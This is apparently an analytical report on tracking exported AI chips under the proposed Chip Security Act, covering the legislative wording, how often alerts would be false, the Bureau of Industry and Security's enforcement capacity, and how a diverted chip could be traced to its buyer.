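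Huizenga (2026) offered a later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the House defense bill on June 28, 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule, which "may include" a duty to report, so the Department could leave the duty out.

If the Department includes it, however, a company would have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted to a country of concern, even without credible information that something was wrong. A chip that stopped replying could trigger a report once the company had had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This is a big improvement on the 2025 wording for smuggled chips that never connect to an outside network.

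The June text also allows the Department to get information without waiting for a company to volunteer it. The Department may itself verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. It may also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips to supply the information for that record. Breaking these rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act and carry the same penalties.

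But the Department would not have to use any of these powers. It could even choose periodic attestation as the mechanism, in which an American or other trusted company confirms that all of its chips are accounted for. A seller or operator would then be reporting on itself. The March 2026 version quoted by Rehman required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version requires it only as far as the Department's own recommendations support it. The Department could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and it met two further conditions.

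In July 2026, the bill's sponsors got it into the manager's amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill, along with two other chip bills, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). A manager's amendment is a package of changes that senior senators have agreed to. On December 3, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the negotiators expected to release the full defense bill within days.

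Congress passes a defense bill every year, which makes it a good bill to attach controversial measures to. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, still put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at no more than 65 percent. The negotiators could also change the June wording. Faisal describes the bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If inventory software is enough, Nvidia might comply with a version of Fleet Intelligence.

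### Is the industry right that tracking is infeasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy had earlier argued that a location mechanism could give hackers a way into chips in American military and government systems. It also warned that extra components would slow the chips and that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

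The Center's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year, and hardly anyone adopted it. The comparison is fair for a mechanism that lets an outsider control a chip, but less so for one that only signs a short message. A badly written signing program could still introduce a flaw, however.

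The June text answers several of these objections by stating that nothing in it directs the Department to require a kill switch, hardware changes, or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. The objection about foreign buyers is harder to dismiss because nobody knows how many would switch suppliers over a location check.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private than its trade association was in public. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

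Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account calls for some caution, but it fits what Nvidia has done since. Nvidia requires neoclouds to verify the location of their chips, so it evidently thinks that some form of verification works. The association's statement could still be true for smaller chipmakers, or for a system that has to resist determined cheating. Foster also said that he never asked Nvidia why it wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily, which is the question that matters most for whether chipmakers would report diversion.

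### How could BIS avoid relying on the chipmaker?

**Mandatory reports** would remove the chipmaker's excuse for silence, and they would help with quiet refusals like the ones Megaspeed met in 2025. A chipmaker could tell an important customer that it had to report. But BIS would need a way to detect missing reports. It could place test chips with cooperating buyers, have them moved without telling the chipmaker, and see what the chipmaker reported. If the chipmaker suppressed one alert in five at random, BIS would catch it 89 percent of the time with ten test chips (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The test would be much less effective against a chipmaker that protected only its largest customers, because BIS can't easily imitate a buyer of 50,000 chips.

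**Outside audits** are better suited to that problem. An auditor could start with the largest accounts and compare the chips delivered with the chips reporting. The auditor would need the original logs, since a summary prepared by the company could leave out signs of diversion. BIS should choose the auditor, or at least approve it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that an insider arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An annual audit might also come too late, since $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks.

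**Direct government access** would be faster. The trusted servers could send each mismatch to BIS and the chipmaker at the same time, so the chipmaker couldn't withhold it. BIS could even run the servers, because anyone with the matching public keys can check a chip's signature. The chipmaker would still have to supply those keys and write firmware that answers BIS's challenges. Foreign customers and governments may object to an American agency collecting data on their computers, and the June text requires the Department to work out how its rules would apply in countries with data-privacy or data-localization laws. Sending BIS only the mismatches would reduce this objection, but BIS would then have to rely on someone else's definition of a mismatch.

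**Whistleblower rewards** could lead insiders to report things that no log contains, such as an instruction to ignore a customer's missing chips. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar program that pays 10 to 30 percent. At those rates, an informant would receive $30 million to $90 million from a fine as large as Seagate's, enough to make up for losing their career.

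Employees like Supermicro's compliance staff, whom senior colleagues allegedly overrode, already know about the wrongdoing and need somewhere outside the company to report it. Rewards would do less when the guilty company is abroad, because informants are paid only if the government collects a fine. Rewards also depend on someone inside the company knowing about the diversion, so they work best alongside automatic alerts. An alert creates a record that employees can see, and a reward gives one of them a reason to come forward if managers conceal it.

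## How many alerts would be false, and what does a silent chip mean?

If trusted servers sent every mismatch straight to BIS, many alerts would concern chips that were never diverted. Nobody knows how many, but most of the innocent causes are routine events in a data center. Simple arithmetic shows how rare false alerts must be for officials to rely on the alerts they receive.

### Why would an honest owner's chip trigger an alert?

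A chip in the right place can reply slowly if its traffic takes a detour. Suppose a data center changes its network provider and every reply takes 15 milliseconds longer. The greatest possible distance between the server and the chips rises by 1,500 kilometers, so the server may no longer be able to confirm where the chips are, although none has moved. But officials can't ignore slow replies, because Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler can deliberately route traffic along a detour to obscure a chip's location.

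Internet addresses can mislead as well. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) describes how the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s whose monitoring systems had internet addresses in China. The B300 is too powerful for the licenses that BIS now considers for China, so this could be evidence of smuggling. But Lava cautioned that a proxy or virtual private network might have relayed the traffic from another country. A fast signed reply to a server in Hong Kong would remove that doubt, because a relay can't speed up a reply.

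Other false alerts come from ordinary business:

| Innocent cause | What a check might show | What would clear the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Network detour | A slow reply | A fast reply to another trusted server |
| Outdated record | A reply from an unexpected place | Delivery papers and a corrected entry |
| Lawful resale | A reply from the new owner's site | A sales contract and the new owner's confirmation |
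| Repair | Silence, or a reply from a repair center | A receipt from the server maker |
| Relocation | Silence, then a reply from the new site | Shipping papers and any license the move required |
| Data center cut off from the internet | Permanent silence | A signed reply that an inspector collects on site |

Only one of these causes, repair, has a measured rate. The American supercomputing center mentioned earlier replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, the owners of 2 million chips would replace 9,000 a year. If each owner took a month to update the registry, about 750 replaced chips would be silent without explanation at any one time. If owners never updated it, the registry would still list 36,000 dead chips after four years.

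This rate covers only physical replacements. The true number of silent chips would be higher, because chips also go silent when their machines are switched off for maintenance, waiting for a new building, or behind a faulty network connection.

### What share of alerts would be true?

Suppose a scheme tracks 2 million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1 percent, or 20,000. If 60 percent of the diverted chips trigger an alert, BIS gets 12,000 true alerts. If 1 percent of the other 1.98 million chips also trigger one, BIS gets 19,800 false alerts, and only 38 percent of all the alerts are true. False alerts outnumber true ones because the scheme tracks 99 times as many legitimate chips as diverted ones.

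In general, if a share d of chips is diverted, a share s of those triggers alerts, and a share f of the rest triggers false alerts, the share of alerts that are true is

ds / (ds + (1 − d)f)

If the false-alert rate falls to 0.1 percent, there are 1,980 false alerts, and 86 percent of all alerts are true. The table shows the results under other assumptions. The 14 percent detection rate comes from the earlier middle estimate for ping-based checks, and the 3 percent diversion rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the world's AI computing power.

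| Diverted | Diverted chips that trigger alerts | Other chips that trigger alerts | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 12,000 | 19,800 | **38%** |
| 1% | 60% | 0.1% | 12,000 | 1,980 | **86%** |
| 1% | 14% | 1% | 2,800 | 19,800 | **12%** |
| 1% | 14% | 0.1% | 2,800 | 1,980 | **59%** |
| 3% | 60% | 1% | 36,000 | 19,400 | **65%** |

These rates have to cover a stated period. If each honest owner's chip had a 0.1 percent chance of failing a check every day, and the failures were independent, about 31 percent of these chips, or roughly 606,000, would fail at least once in a year. Repeated checks help catch a smuggler who connects by mistake, but they also give honest owners' chips more chances to fail. BIS could avoid most of these alerts by waiting until a chip had failed for a week, and that delay would matter little against schemes that ran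 for months.

The number of false alerts also depends on what counts as an alert. False alerts should be rare if only a fast reply from a forbidden place counts. Counting missing and slow replies too would catch more of the smugglers who keep their clusters offline, but it would also cause many more false alerts.

### How do banks' alerts compare?

Banks have run a similar system on a large scale for decades. Software flags unusual transactions, staff review the alerts, and the banks send suspicious-activity reports to the US Treasury. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 percent of reports.

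Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one follow-up for every 625 alerts. The figure is crude because it combines a total with a median, and the Institute had an interest in showing that the system wastes banks' time. A report can also be useful without a follow-up, because investigators can search the Treasury's database without telling the bank. Still, if chip alerts were nearly this unproductive, officials would soon stop reading them.

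Chip alerts are likely to be more reliable than bank alerts, because a chip's location is a physical fact that someone can test again. A bank has to guess at a customer's intentions, and a large cash deposit might come from a drug dealer or a busy restaurant. But a silent chip is more like an unusual deposit, because officials have to work out why it is silent.

Chipmakers could also come to share banks' incentives. A bank risks a penalty for failing to report a suspicious customer and very little for reporting an innocent one, so it tends to report too much. If the Chip Security Act passes and the Commerce Department requires chipmakers to report failed checks, they might likewise report every chip that goes silent without explanation and leave BIS to sort through the reports.

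### How many cases would the alerts make?

Officials would not have to investigate 31,800 alerts separately. Chips travel in deliveries and run in clusters, so one event usually affects many chips at once.

Suppose the 2 million chips were sold in 5,000 deliveries of 400, and the 12,000 true alerts come from 30 of those deliveries. Suppose also that 18,000 of the 19,800 false alerts come from 45 sites where 400 chips share one cause, such as a move or a network fault, and the other 1,800 are individual failures across many data centers. BIS would then have 75 large cases, of which 30, or 40 percent, would be real, and a list of individual failures that could wait. Grouping hardly changes the share that are true, but it gives BIS 75 cases to look into first instead of 31,800 alerts.

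Grouping the chips also helps officials tell the cases apart. If 400 chips from one **shipment** have never replied, somebody may have diverted the whole shipment before installation. A power cut is the likely cause if 400 chips at one **site** were bought in different years and all stop replying in the same minute. Grouping by **customer** would have been the most useful in the Supermicro case, because Company-1 would have had overdue chips in one delivery after another.

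A smuggler could respond by buying ten chips through each of 40 shell companies. Each company's ten chips would then look like a few scattered failures. Officials could still connect the buyers through a shared payer, freight forwarder or warehouse, but only if they had those records and compared them with the alerts.

Small thefts from large sites would also be hard to detect. A site with 10,000 chips would normally replace about 45 a year, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by a dozen. If an employee sold one eight-chip server and reported the chips as broken, the extra replacements would probably not stand out. Selling 45 chips this way would double the replacement rate, which would be noticeable.

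### What does a silent chip mean?

Suppose that most smuggled clusters stay offline, so 70 percent of diverted chips are silent in a given month, compared with 2 percent of legitimate chips. Of the 2 million tracked chips, 14,000 diverted ones and 39,600 legitimate ones would be silent. A silent chip would have a 26 percent chance of having been diverted. That is far above the 1 percent chance for a random tracked chip, but it's a poor basis for accusing anyone.

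If an honest owner receives a delivery of 400 chips, about eight should be silent, and random failures would practically never silence all 400. Only a shared cause could silence the whole delivery, and shared causes are easier to check. If the data center is behind schedule, there should be a construction site. If the owner keeps the cluster offline for security, an inspector can see it running.

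Suppose 50 of the 5,000 deliveries are diverted and 35 of those are completely silent. If 0.5 percent of the honest deliveries are also completely silent, that adds about 25, so 35 of the 60 silent deliveries, or 58 percent, would be diverted. If BIS let owners declare delays and offline sites in advance, and these declarations explained 20 of the 25 honest cases, the share would rise to 35 of the remaining 40, or 88 percent. BIS would have to verify the declarations, since a smuggler could also make one.

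But silence is much weaker evidence of diversion when honest owners often leave new chips switched off. If 5 percent of honest deliveries were completely silent, that would be almost 250 deliveries, and the chance that a silent delivery had been diverted would fall to 12 percent.

That may be realistic. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If the 2 million tracked chips had included them, 30 percent of the registry would have been silent because of a Chinese import policy. Officials would have needed to know about the warehouses to interpret the missing replies, and would still have needed visits to confirm the chips were there.

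The meaning of a chip's silence also depends on its history. A chip that replied from its declared site for two years and then stopped may well have broken, while one that has never replied better fits the smuggling schemes that have been prosecuted.

### Is an H200 in China evidence of smuggling?

An H200 in Shenzhen no longer proves a violation, because a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security lets exporters apply for licenses to sell such chips to customers in China. The US government takes 25 percent of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

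The new policy covers only exports from the United States. By default, the Bureau still refuses licenses to re-export H200s to China from a third country or to transfer them to a new owner inside China. A location check would therefore give the same result for three H200s in the same Shenzhen data center even though their legal positions could differ. Nvidia might have shipped the first under a license to the company that runs it. A reseller in Malaysia might have sent the second without a license. An approved Chinese customer might have bought the third and resold it without permission.

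BIS has approved far more sales than have taken place. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, and approvals for more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the license records are marked "Approved, not shipped".

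Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each.

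On November 17, Colette Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government seems content to leave the policy open. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

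At about $34,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 H200s. If all of them were tracked and replied from China, and the registry had no license data, they would produce more than twice as many false alerts as the total number of alerts in the earlier example. The Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips is harder to explain, because it would cost about $20 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips as sold, some may have come from other sellers, or the reported number may be wrong.

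A registry that listed each H200's license would fix much of this problem. The January rule already requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every licensed shipment before it leaves the country, which would be a convenient time to collect serial numbers. But a license entry can be misleading. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that may be fronts for smuggling.

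Approved customers also have a strong reason to resell. AsiaOne reports that at the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. A location check would probably miss such a resale because the chip was already in China. The check works much better for Blackwell chips such as the B200. These exceed the limits in the January rule, so one that replies from China almost certainly got there illegally.

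### In what order should officials check an alert?

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings as the first line of detection, video inspections to corroborate the results, and site visits for high-risk exports or anomalies. A full sequence could start with the cheapest steps and delay contact with the owner:

1. **Automated recheck.** The trusted servers repeat the ping for a week, at different hours and from several places. This should clear most brief faults and some network detours.
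2. **Records.** Software looks for a license, repair receipt, resale notice or declared outage that explains the alert, then groups the remaining alerts. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the document review.
3. **Outside information.** An official asks the seller whether the customer took delivery and the landlord whether the data center has enough space and power.
4. **Proof from the owner.** The owner has a few days to explain and to show the chips, through signed replies, a return request, or a live video tour in which the official gives unpredictable instructions.
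5. **Inspection.** Officers visit the site, test a random sample of chips and collect documents.

Every step can also clear a smuggler by mistake. Take the 75 large cases, with 30 real and 45 false. Suppose steps 2 to 4 each clear 70 percent of the false cases that reach them and wrongly clear 10 percent of the real ones. Inspectors would then visit about 23 sites and find diversion at 22 of them, but eight real schemes would escape, perhaps by using documents like the false leases in the Supermicro case.

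The fourth step, asking the owner for signed replies, also warns a smuggler, who can then switch off the remaining chips, close the company and order through another one. If an unlicensed B200 replies quickly to a server in Hong Kong, officials should therefore skip that step and go straight to investigators. In the Houston case, agents got useful evidence by watching the warehouse for a day before detaining the goods.

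### Who pays for a false alert?

A wrongly suspected customer may lose far more than the check costs. Suppose BIS holds a delivery of 400 chips for 30 days while it investigates, and the buyer could have rented out each chip for $2 an hour. The buyer would lose $576,000 in revenue. If BIS did this in all 45 false cases, the buyers would lose about $26 million, twice the highest estimate of the trusted servers' annual cost.

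Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who criticized the Chip Security Act in Tech Policy Press, argued that law-abiding companies would bear most of the burden, including reporting false positives, while smugglers would find ways around the system. He is probably right that some honest companies would suffer. A small cloud company in Malaysia with poor network connections would trigger more alerts than a large American one and have fewer lawyers to answer them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in effect that location verification would let American companies export more chips, because BIS would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread diversion. Honest buyers as a group might well gain, but that would not compensate the ones BIS had wrongly held up.

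BIS could reduce the harm by letting installed chips keep running during an inquiry, holding new orders only when a large share of a customer's chips is unexplained, and setting itself a deadline for deciding. These limits would give smugglers a little more time, but a short hold on the next order would still have mattered in a scheme that lasted as long as Company-1's.

But BIS can't limit what a chipmaker does on its own. A chipmaker that sees an alert can turn a customer away without giving a reason, and a small customer may never learn that it lost its supply because of a network fault. A right to a prompt recheck would help, because an honest owner could produce signed replies or invite an inspector, while a smuggler whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to do either.

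## Could enforcement agencies keep up with the alerts?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that his enforcement staff have "more cases and leads than they can handle". Besides AI chips, they enforce the controls on firearms, chipmaking equipment and design software. Chip tracking alerts would give them more leads, and whether staff could use the alerts would depend mostly on how many hours each case takes.

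### How large is BIS?

| | Latest figure | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million (fiscal 2026) | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement staff posted abroad | 25 | 65 |
| End-use checks | More than 1,400 (fiscal 2024) | |

The 2026 total comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, and the enforcement figures come from Kessler. In the Supermicro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China within three weeks. The enforcement budget, which covers every controlled product, is less than a quarter of that amount.

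The count of end-use checks comes from the findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), a proposal to post more officers abroad. BIS made the checks in 60 countries but had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. If those officers did all the checks, each would have done about 130. Kessler's figure of 25 may include other kinds of staff.

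The Commerce Department's inspector general reports that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG, 2026). The audit also found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of these checks, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026). If BIS struggles to monitor the few checks it already makes, more alerts may not lead to more action.

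The number of investigations BIS opens and closes is harder to find. *Export Controls* (2025), from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports 1,846 enforcement actions for 2023. But that total includes warning letters and detained shipments as well as criminal charges. Caseloads are more informative. Dunlap, a former senior agent, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that many agents might be managing 30 cases at a time, including some that BIS does not lead. He added that a full investigation takes years when agents have that many complicated cases.

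BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, nearly double its current budget. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who could also testify in court. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill 32 to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill includes the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). The Senate version has $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

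Neither bill had become law by early December. The fiscal year began under a stopgap law (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026), and such laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's spending. Even with the money, BIS would need time to more than double its enforcement staff. About 9 percent of BIS's positions were vacant in late 2024, according to GAO.

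Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says fines would cover the cost of new agents. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $486,000 each. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), by the enforcement unit's chief, says the unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But much of this money comes from a few large companies. Applied Materials alone agreed to pay $252 million in 2026. Alerts that lead to shell companies would bring in much less, because a shell company that has already closed pays nothing.

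### Records and partners

To clear an alert, an analyst has to find the right records quickly. According to GAO, license records are spread across an unclassified BIS system, a classified Defense Department system, a classified website and classified email. Energy Department officials, who help review license applications, told GAO that searching these systems takes a long time. They do not always know when BIS has written a report on a foreign buyer. An analyst checking whether an H200 in Shenzhen had a license might have similar trouble.

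BIS would also have to protect a chip registry from hackers. FedScoop reports that BIS failed to stop simulated cyberattacks by the Commerce Department's inspector general, in which testers extracted thousands of fictitious personal and business records. A registry with the locations and owners of millions of valuable chips would give hackers more reason to attack BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't complete most serious cases alone. It relies on the Justice Department for prosecutions and often shares investigations with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. These agencies work together in the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which has teams of agents and prosecutors in 17 US locations. The Strike Force's work covers Russia and Iran as well as China, and in an early tally BIS credited it with 25 criminal cases. If tracking uncovered ten real schemes a month,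 it would produce more than 25 potential prosecutions within three months.

Investigators also need help from abroad. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the United States can follow chips through foreign companies without formal agreements, because investigators would need those companies' records and perhaps access to their buildings. So even a well-staffed BIS could wait months for a reply from Malaysia or Thailand.

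### When does a backlog grow?

A backlog grows when cases arrive faster than staff can close them. If A cases arrive each month, each case takes H hours, and S people each have h hours a month for casework, the backlog grows whenever

A × H > S × h

Suppose BIS assigns 20 people to chip alerts, and each has 130 hours a month for casework. Software groups the alerts into 25 cases a month, and 40 percent of them are real, as in the earlier example of false alerts. If a case takes 130 hours on average, the team clears 20 a month and the backlog grows by five. After a year, 60 cases are waiting, and a new one would wait three months before anyone opened it. Adding five people would stop the backlog from growing.

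One case per person per month roughly matches Dunlap's estimate. If a typical case stays open for two years, an agent with a steady load of 30 closes 15 a year, or slightly more than one a month.

Better ranking can let the team spend more of the same number of hours on real cases. If the team takes cases in order of arrival, it clears eight real ones a month and leaves two waiting. If it could pick out the real cases first, it would clear all ten, and the backlog would contain only false cases.

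That benefit largely disappears if false cases are quick to clear. A repair receipt or a signed reply might settle a false case in 20 hours, while a real case takes 295. The average case still takes 130 hours, but false cases now account for only 300 of the 3,250 hours of new work each month. Skipping all of them would let the team clear about nine real cases instead of eight.

The table compares ranking with extra staff under both assumptions, and also shows what happens if three times as many cases arrive.

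| Cases a month | Staff | Order | Real cases cleared if every case takes 130 hours | Real cases cleared if false ones take 20 hours and real ones 295 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (10 real) | 20 | Arrival | 8 | 8 |
| 25 (10 real) | 20 | Real cases first | 10 | 9 |
| 25 (10 real) | 25 | Arrival | 10 | 10 |
| 75 (30 real) | 20 | Arrival | 8 | 8 |
| 75 (30 real) | 20 | Real cases first | **20** | **9** |
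| 75 (30 real) | 40 | Arrival | 16 | 16 |

With 75 cases a month, perfect ranking helps more than doubling the staff if all cases take equally long, but hardly helps if real cases take most of the time. The second assumption seems more realistic, since an agent can dismiss a network fault much faster than build a criminal case. Ranking the real cases by size would still help. Company-1 allegedly bought about 200 times as many chips as were in the completed exports in the Florida case, so a team with time for nine cases should include any case as large as Company-1's.

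### Does tracking save investigators' time or use it up?

Avellar and Grunewald favor methods that can expand without many more government staff, partly because they think even $450 million would leave BIS short of resources. Supporters of the Chip Security Act similarly expect investigators to use location checks to decide where to look.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more skeptical. It notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, which is another innocent reason for a chip to be silent. CSIS recommends putting more investigators and attachés in transshipment countries and improving the analysis of supply-chain data. In 2024, BIS officials also expressed doubts about location tracking, according to Export Compliance Daily.

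Both sides could be right, because tracking can shorten each investigation while adding to the number of cases. Suppose agents investigate ten smuggling cases a month from tips, at 295 hours each, and a registry saves 60 hours per case by identifying the first buyer of any seized chips. That frees 600 hours a month. If the alerts also add 15 false cases a month at 20 hours each, agents still save 300 hours. With 45 false cases, they would spend 300 more hours than before. The break-even point is 30 false cases a month, or six if each takes 100 hours to clear.

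This leaves out the real cases that BIS would not otherwise have found. Ten a month would take another 2,350 hours, even at the shorter length of 235 hours each. Finding such cases is the purpose of tracking, but BIS would need about 18 more people to handle them.

A pilot could show which effect is larger. BIS could track the chips of a few hundred customers for a year and record how long staff spend on each alert, how many alerts lead to a detained shipment or a charge, and whether registry data shorten investigations that began with a tip. BIS would first have to measure staff time, because GAO found that the bureau's workload figures do not include how long each activity takes. GAO also found that BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016.

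A low rate of criminal charges alone would not prove that the alerts were useless, because agents might not have had time to pursue them. The pilot should therefore have enough staff to fully investigate a random sample of alerts.

### Who else could do the work?

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to inspect data centers, direct video tours, trace shipping documents and check how exporters vet their customers. No such accreditation system exists yet. Auditors could work in the dozens of countries where BIS has no officer, and BIS could charge the inspected companies for the auditors' time.

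But auditors have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. BIS could assign the auditors itself and repeat some of their inspections. If an auditor approved five sites with missing chips and BIS had a 10 percent chance of rechecking each approved site, it would have a 41 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Raising the recheck rate to 25 percent would increase that chance to 76 percent, but it would also use more of the officers' time, which the auditors are supposed to save.

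Software could take over much of the paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform where companies upload invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts, and language models compare them. The earlier example of false alerts included 1,800 individual chip failures. Spending two hours on each would take 3,600 hours, more than a 20-person team has in a month. If software compared the documents and a person spent five minutes on each result, the work would take 150 hours.

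However, a smuggler can use the same kind of model to forge a consistent set of papers, so the software needs records from someone else, such as the carrier's tracking data or the landlord's lease.

Automated review has conflicts of interest too. The companies that make the best language models also use large numbers of controlled chips, so a model could review its own developer's suppliers. A software vendor that also helps exporters prepare their documents would have a reason to let those documents pass. BIS managers under pressure to reduce a backlog could set the software to close doubtful cases. BIS could guard against these problems by adding forged files to the queue to test whether the software catches them, and by having people recheck a random sample of closed cases.

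Exporters could often make the first inquiry most quickly, because they already have the customer's orders, contacts and delivery records. But they also have the most direct conflict of interest, because an exporter that clears an alert keeps the customer. An exporter might also warn a smuggler just by asking questions. BIS could limit the exporter's role to supplying evidence. For example, BIS could receive each alert at the same time as the exporter, tell the exporter when not to contact the customer, and give it ten days to send its records. BIS would then decide whether to close the case.

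These measures mainly save time on false cases. If they cut the time BIS spends on a false case from 20 hours to five, the monthly workload of the team in the queue example would fall from 3,250 to 3,025 hours, still above the 2,600 available. Private auditors and exporters cannot execute search warrants or arrest anyone, so the government would still have to do the long investigations.

BIS could save more time by reserving full criminal investigations for some of the real cases. In others, it could restrict exports to the foreign company by adding it to the Entity List, as it did with 465 parties in 2023, according to GAO. If five of the ten real cases each month ended in a listing after 60 hours of work, the team's workload would fall to 2,075 hours, and the same 20 people could keep up. A listing may take more than 60 hours, because other agencies take part in the decision. A smuggler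 can also replace a listed company with a new one, so agents would still need time to pursue the people behind the largest schemes.

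## What can be done once a chip is found in a prohibited country?

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 50 eight-chip B200 servers in March. In September, one of the chips sends a fast, signed reply to a trusted server in Hong Kong, and repeated checks give the same result. BIS does not license chips as powerful as the B200 for China, so somebody almost certainly sent it there illegally. Officials have a fair chance of finding the seller and stopping the next delivery, but very little chance of getting the chip back.

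### Tracing the chip to its buyer

Nvidia's records show which server maker received the chip. The server maker can match the chip to a server, and the server to an order. If the order went through a distributor and a reseller, the distributor has to name the reseller, and the reseller has to name the Malaysian company. With a complete registry, a single search would identify that company.

Investigators can use the order to find other documents. Avellar and Grunewald list those an auditor would compare, including the invoice, the end-user statement, the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. The waybill identifies the shipper, and the tracking data show where the crates went. If the crates went to a freight forwarder near Kuala Lumpur airport but the end-user statement names a data center in Johor, an investigator can ask the data center whether the servers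 ever arrived. Bank records identify the payer. Dollar transfers usually pass through a US bank, which has to answer a US subpoena.

The reply also casts suspicion on the other 399 chips in the delivery, and on other orders with the same buyer, payer or forwarder.

BIS can't easily force a Malaysian reseller to hand over its records. If the servers came from a factory in Taiwan, there may be no US export filing either. Any papers for the shipment from Malaysia to China are probably false.

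The early steps of an investigation can take months, as they did in the Megaspeed case. According to a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, and in May 2025, at least four months later, asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. With a registry, BIS could have looked up those sales on the first day.

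### What does the location prove?

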